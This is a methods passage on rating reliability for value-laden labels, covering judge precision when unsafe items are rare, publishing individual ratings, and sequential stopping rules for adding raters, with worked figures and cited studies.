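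When unsafe outputs are rare, a judge can agree with human raters on nearly every item and still be wrong in many of its "unsafe" verdicts. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, the main AI judge agreed with the human reference on whether a reply was unsafe in 178 of 185 cases (96%, kappa 0.780). These figures imply that only about 15 replies were unsafe by the human reference. The judge flagged about 20, and six of those were safe by that reference, so roughly three in ten of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. A larger panel might not change much here, because the two people who produced the reference agreed on nearly everything and the limit is the small number of unsafe examples.

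### What to publish with the labels

Individual ratings are the most useful thing a dataset can include. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe four levels of detail in published datasets. The most common is a single final label per item. Other datasets give vote shares or each person's anonymous ratings, and a few add information about raters' backgrounds. With only the final labels, nobody can work out the ceiling, compare unanimous items with split ones or try a different voting rule.

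Vote shares are enough for those purposes, but they don't show which votes came from the same person, as an anonymous identifier for each rater would. In a collection of emotion labels that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label for disgust. Such low agreement could mean careless work or a real difference in outlook, and telling them apart requires each rater's full record. With identifiers, researchers can resample whole raters when calculating margins of error. Prabhakaran and colleagues also recommend publishing raters' backgrounds where this can be done responsibly, and explaining how raters were recruited, selected and assigned to items.

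Reports should give the reliability of both a single rater and the panel, as Wong and Paritosh recommend. When the panel decides by majority, its figure has to measure the reliability of the verdicts rather than the vote shares.

A report of these figures should also give the balance of labels. In the worked example, suppose "harmful" is the majority label on half of the clear items and half of the close ones. Single-rater reliability is then 0.40, and the reliability of a three-person majority verdict is 0.57. If "not harmful" is the majority label on every item instead, the two figures fall to 0.13 and 0.19. Yet people disagree on each item just as much in both cases, and a second panel of three would reverse 22% of verdicts in either one. Publishing this flip rate as well would keep readers from concluding that the second dataset's raters are much worse.

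If experts or authors settle disagreements after the vote, the original ratings should stay in the record. *AURA-Eval* stores its final labels separately from the individual ones so that later discussion does not erase the disagreement. A paper should also state how ties and "unsure" answers were counted and which items were dropped.

Keeping the ratings also protects researchers from having to withdraw results they can no longer check. An earlier draft of *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reported how well people agreed with its automated safety judge on 200 replies. The paper withdrew that result because the completed label sheets could not be recovered. A later version of the answer key labeled only two of 200 items unsafe, so a judge that called everything safe would have scored 99% against it.

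## Adding raters only where the vote is close

A fixed panel size wastes ratings on obvious items and leaves close ones unsettled. The alternative is to collect ratings one at a time and stop once the majority is secure enough.

The simplest version changes no verdicts. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) describes a dataset in which two people first judged whether each comment on a news article was hateful. If the first two raters agree, a third vote cannot change the majority, so a panel of three needs its third member only when they disagree. On the fasting answer, this takes 2.48 raters on average instead of 3. Rapidata, a commercial labelling service, offers a similar option, documented in *Early Stopping*, that stops collecting votes once a set number of people agree.

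A large panel still needs many raters if it stops only once the remaining votes can't change the verdict. A panel of 25, for example, needs 13 matching votes, which takes about 14 raters on average even when 90% of the population agrees. Using fewer raters means stopping while later votes could still reverse the verdict.

### The stopping rule

The rule takes as input a prior for the items' support rates, an error threshold and a maximum panel size. For each item, it returns either a verdict or the label "contested".

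1. Collect three ratings.
2. From the votes and the prior, estimate the chance that the population majority disagrees with the panel's majority.
3. If that chance is at or below the threshold, stop and return the panel's majority as the verdict.
4. If the panel has reached its maximum size, stop and return "contested".
5. Otherwise, add one rater and go back to step 2.

With a uniform prior, step 2 is the coin-tossing calculation from the section on resampling. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the maximum is 25 raters. After a 3–0 vote the chance is 6.3%, so a fourth person rates the item. A 4–0 vote lowers it to 3.1%, and the rule stops. If one of the first four raters dissents, the rule continues until the vote is 6–1, when the chance is 3.5%; at 5–1 it is still 6.3%. The later stopping points are 8–2, 9–3, 11–4, 12–5, 14–6, 15–7 and 17–8.

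The table gives exact results for three kinds of item, with two fixed panels for comparison.

| Support rate | Average raters | Verdict matches population majority | Verdict contradicts it | Contested | Error, fixed panel of 13 | Error, fixed panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6 | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 13.2 | 79% | 1.2% | 19% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 55% | 19.1 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 36% | 31% |

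A dataset with equal numbers of all three would take an average of 12.6 raters per item. Fixed panels always return a verdict, so for a fair comparison each contested item should get whichever label leads after 25 votes. The sequential rule is then wrong on 11.3% of items, compared with 14.0% for fixed panels of 13 and 10.8% for fixed panels of 25, which need about twice as many ratings as the sequential rule.

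Almost all of the reduction in raters comes from the clearer items. The fasting answer, with 60% support, would take 17.7 raters on average and still end up contested about half the time.

### Two ways to spend the next rating

Kumar, Sandler and Varshavskaya (2024) describe two strategies in *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*. The first is the rule above, which keeps adding ratings to an item until confidence passes a threshold or the item reaches its maximum. They recommend it when items arrive in a stream or when the budget can't cover them all. The second, for a fixed set of items, gives every item one rating, then gives each further rating to whichever item is currently least certain, until the money runs out.

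The second strategy also needs a maximum number of ratings per item, or evenly split items will use up the budget. With a uniform prior, the chance that the population majority disagrees with the raters' majority is 39% for an item at 6–5 and 31% for an item at 2–1. The next rating therefore goes to the 6–5 item, which already has eleven, although a fourth rating on the 2–1 item would probably be more useful.

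Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, a survey of such methods, warn against choosing items by how mixed their votes are. An item with one vote shows no disagreement, so it never gets a second, and the added ratings go to only a few items. Estimating the chance that the majority is wrong avoids this problem, because that chance is still 25% after a single vote.

A more ambitious approach predicts how much the next rating would help. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* tested this on its emotion labels, using features available before anyone had rated the item. The learned policy beat spreading ratings evenly across items at all five budgets on two datasets. It did worse than even spreading on the third, because the features barely predicted which items needed more raters. Simpler rules based on the model's uncertainty were unreliable, and some did clearly worse than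 even spreading.

### Measured savings

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) ran the published test closest to a value judgement in *How Many Workers to Ask?*. They used 500 web pages, each already sorted by about 100 people into four categories by amount of adult content, much like film ratings. They treated the majority of all the votes on a page as the right answer, shuffled the votes, and revealed them one at a time. Over 100 runs, stopping early gave a better trade-off between errors and ratings than fixed panels did. They graph the result but give no single percentage for the saving.

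In one language task, people judged whether one sentence follows from another, with ten votes per item. Stopping early gave the same error rate as using all ten votes, about 11%, with an average of about six votes per item.

Their rule stops when the leading label is ahead by at least

C√t − εt

votes, where t is the number of votes so far and C and ε are constants set in advance. The first term is there because chance leads grow roughly with √t. The second gradually lowers the bar, so that very close items do not consume too many ratings. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, for instance, the required lead peaks at five votes after 25 ratings and reaches zero after 100. In their simulations, values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best. The rule thus gives close items a less certain verdict where the rule above would call them contested.

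The gains can be small. Muhammadi and colleagues tested several ways of allocating labels across 159 photographs of faces, where people had to say whether a smile showed enjoyment or was merely social. With an average of three labels per face, spreading the labels evenly gave 66.5% accuracy, and giving the next label to the least certain face gave 68.0%. With an average of four, the figures were 66.4% and 70.6%. Only about 62% of the individual labels were right, so each extra label was not very informative.

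Kumar and colleagues report a larger reduction in labels, but with simulated labellers whose accuracy was estimated beforehand. When the labellers were 80% to 100% accurate, the threshold strategy matched the error rate of a five-person majority with a reported average of 2.75 labels per item, although it labelled 4,517 items within a limit of 15,000 labels, which implies about 3.3. When they were 60% to 90% accurate, it needed an average of 4.07. Value-laden items are closer to the second case, and many are harder still, since a support rate of 55% would correspond to labellers who are barely better than chance.

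### Verdicts from lucky runs

With a 5% threshold, more than 5% of verdicts can still be wrong on some kinds of item. In the table, a quarter of the verdicts on items with 55% support contradict the population majority.

The 5% limit holds on average if the prior is right. If support rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule returns a verdict on 79% of items, and 3.5% of those verdicts are wrong. The errors are concentrated on close items, because the rule checks after every vote and stops as soon as the lead looks decisive. For an item that splits the population exactly in half, a single check after 25 votes would find a lead of at least 17–8 only 11% of the time, but checking after every vote produces a verdict 36% of the time. With no maximum panel size, the rule would eventually return a verdict on every such item, with either label equally likely.

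Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, explain that ordinary error bounds assume a sample size fixed in advance, whereas here the votes themselves determine when to stop. They offer a rule that remains valid however often one checks. It also starts from a uniform prior, but after n votes with m in the minority it stops only when

(n + 1) · C(n, m) / 2ⁿ ≤ 0.05

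where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m of the n votes. The left-hand side is the updated probability density at a support rate of one half. Whatever the true support rate, unless it is exactly one half, the chance of ever stopping on the wrong label is at most 5%.

The guarantee requires more raters, since the earliest stop is at 8–0 instead of 4–0. With a maximum of 25 raters, items with 90% support take 12.5 raters on average instead of 5.6. Only about a quarter of items with 70% support get a verdict, and 97% of items with 55% support are contested. Other guarantees require even more. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) applies the idea to repeated answers from an AI model. Its certified rule cannot stop before 53 unanimous answers, so it saves no answers when the limit is 20 per question.

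The cheaper rule is probably good enough for a large dataset where some wrong labels on close items are acceptable. If each verdict will be relied on individually, the stricter rule is safer because of its guarantee.

### Wrong priors and unrepresentative raters

A uniform prior can be badly wrong for a particular dataset, as it is for the offensiveness ratings. If four raters unanimously choose the rarer label, the rule stops adding raters at an estimated error of 3.1%, but the fitted model gives about a 41% chance that most people would choose the common label. Under that model, three unanimous votes for the common label would already have been enough.

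Abraham and colleagues provide some support for a roughly uniform prior. In 2,700 items from Microsoft's internal labelling platform, each with at least 50 answers, the gap between the two most common answers was spread fairly evenly over a wide range. But those items came from many tasks, and the gaps in a set of borderline moral questions could be distributed quite differently. A pilot with several ratings per item is a better source for the prior.

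No stopping rule detects a bias that the raters share. If 90% of them misread the task in the same way, the rule will stop after five or six ratings on average, nearly always with the wrong verdict, and the short panel will make the item look easy. Response order can also matter if early raters differ from later ones, because the early raters decide the obvious items and leave only the close ones for the rest. Assigning raters to items at random reduces this problem.

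Some methods save money by choosing raters as well as items, which is riskier when values are involved. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predicted which raters would disagree with the eventual majority and cancelled their assignments. On two sets of images, this removed over 35% of repeated labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority verdicts. That is sensible if dissent comes from tiredness or a blurry picture. But Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, studied 170 people labelling hate speech and linked their decisions to age, personality and other differences. Cancelling half of the raters who would call the fasting answer "not harmful" would raise the apparent support for "harmful" from 60% to 75%.

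### What to do with contested items

"Contested" means only that 25 raters did not settle the item. The label covers votes from 13–12 to 16–9, and about one in five items with 70% support gets it. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a rule that collects repeated answers from an AI model and can stop early, answer at the end of its budget or refuse. The paper says a refusal reflects the rule and its budget and does not mean the question is unanswerable. On a set of school mathematics problems, the rule drew 22.3% fewer answers than always drawing eight, but it refused 18.8% of the questions.

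For a contested item, a vote share with an interval is more informative than a verdict. A 14–11 vote for "harmful" gives a share of 56%, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 73%, so the population may lean either way. Showing that opinion is close to evenly divided takes far more raters, about 385 for a margin of error of five points.

Vote shares from items that stopped early can overstate the majority, because the rule stops when the vote happens to be lopsided. The fasting answer would average 65% "harmful" votes across all the ways its panel could end, although the true support for that verdict is 60%. Anyone who wants accurate shares should rate a random sample of items with full panels, or at least publish the stopping rule with the votes.

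Some decisions need a yes or a no, such as whether a moderation team leaves a post up or takes it down. When the rule returns "contested", the team could follow whichever label leads after 25 votes. For contested items with 55% support, this matches the population majority 64% of the time, and by the earlier calculation a mistake overrules only an extra 10% of people. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a default chosen in advance makes more sense, such as removing a post only when the rule returns "harmful". Liu and colleagues suggest passing refused cases to a person or increasing the budget, and a team could do the same with high-stakes posts.
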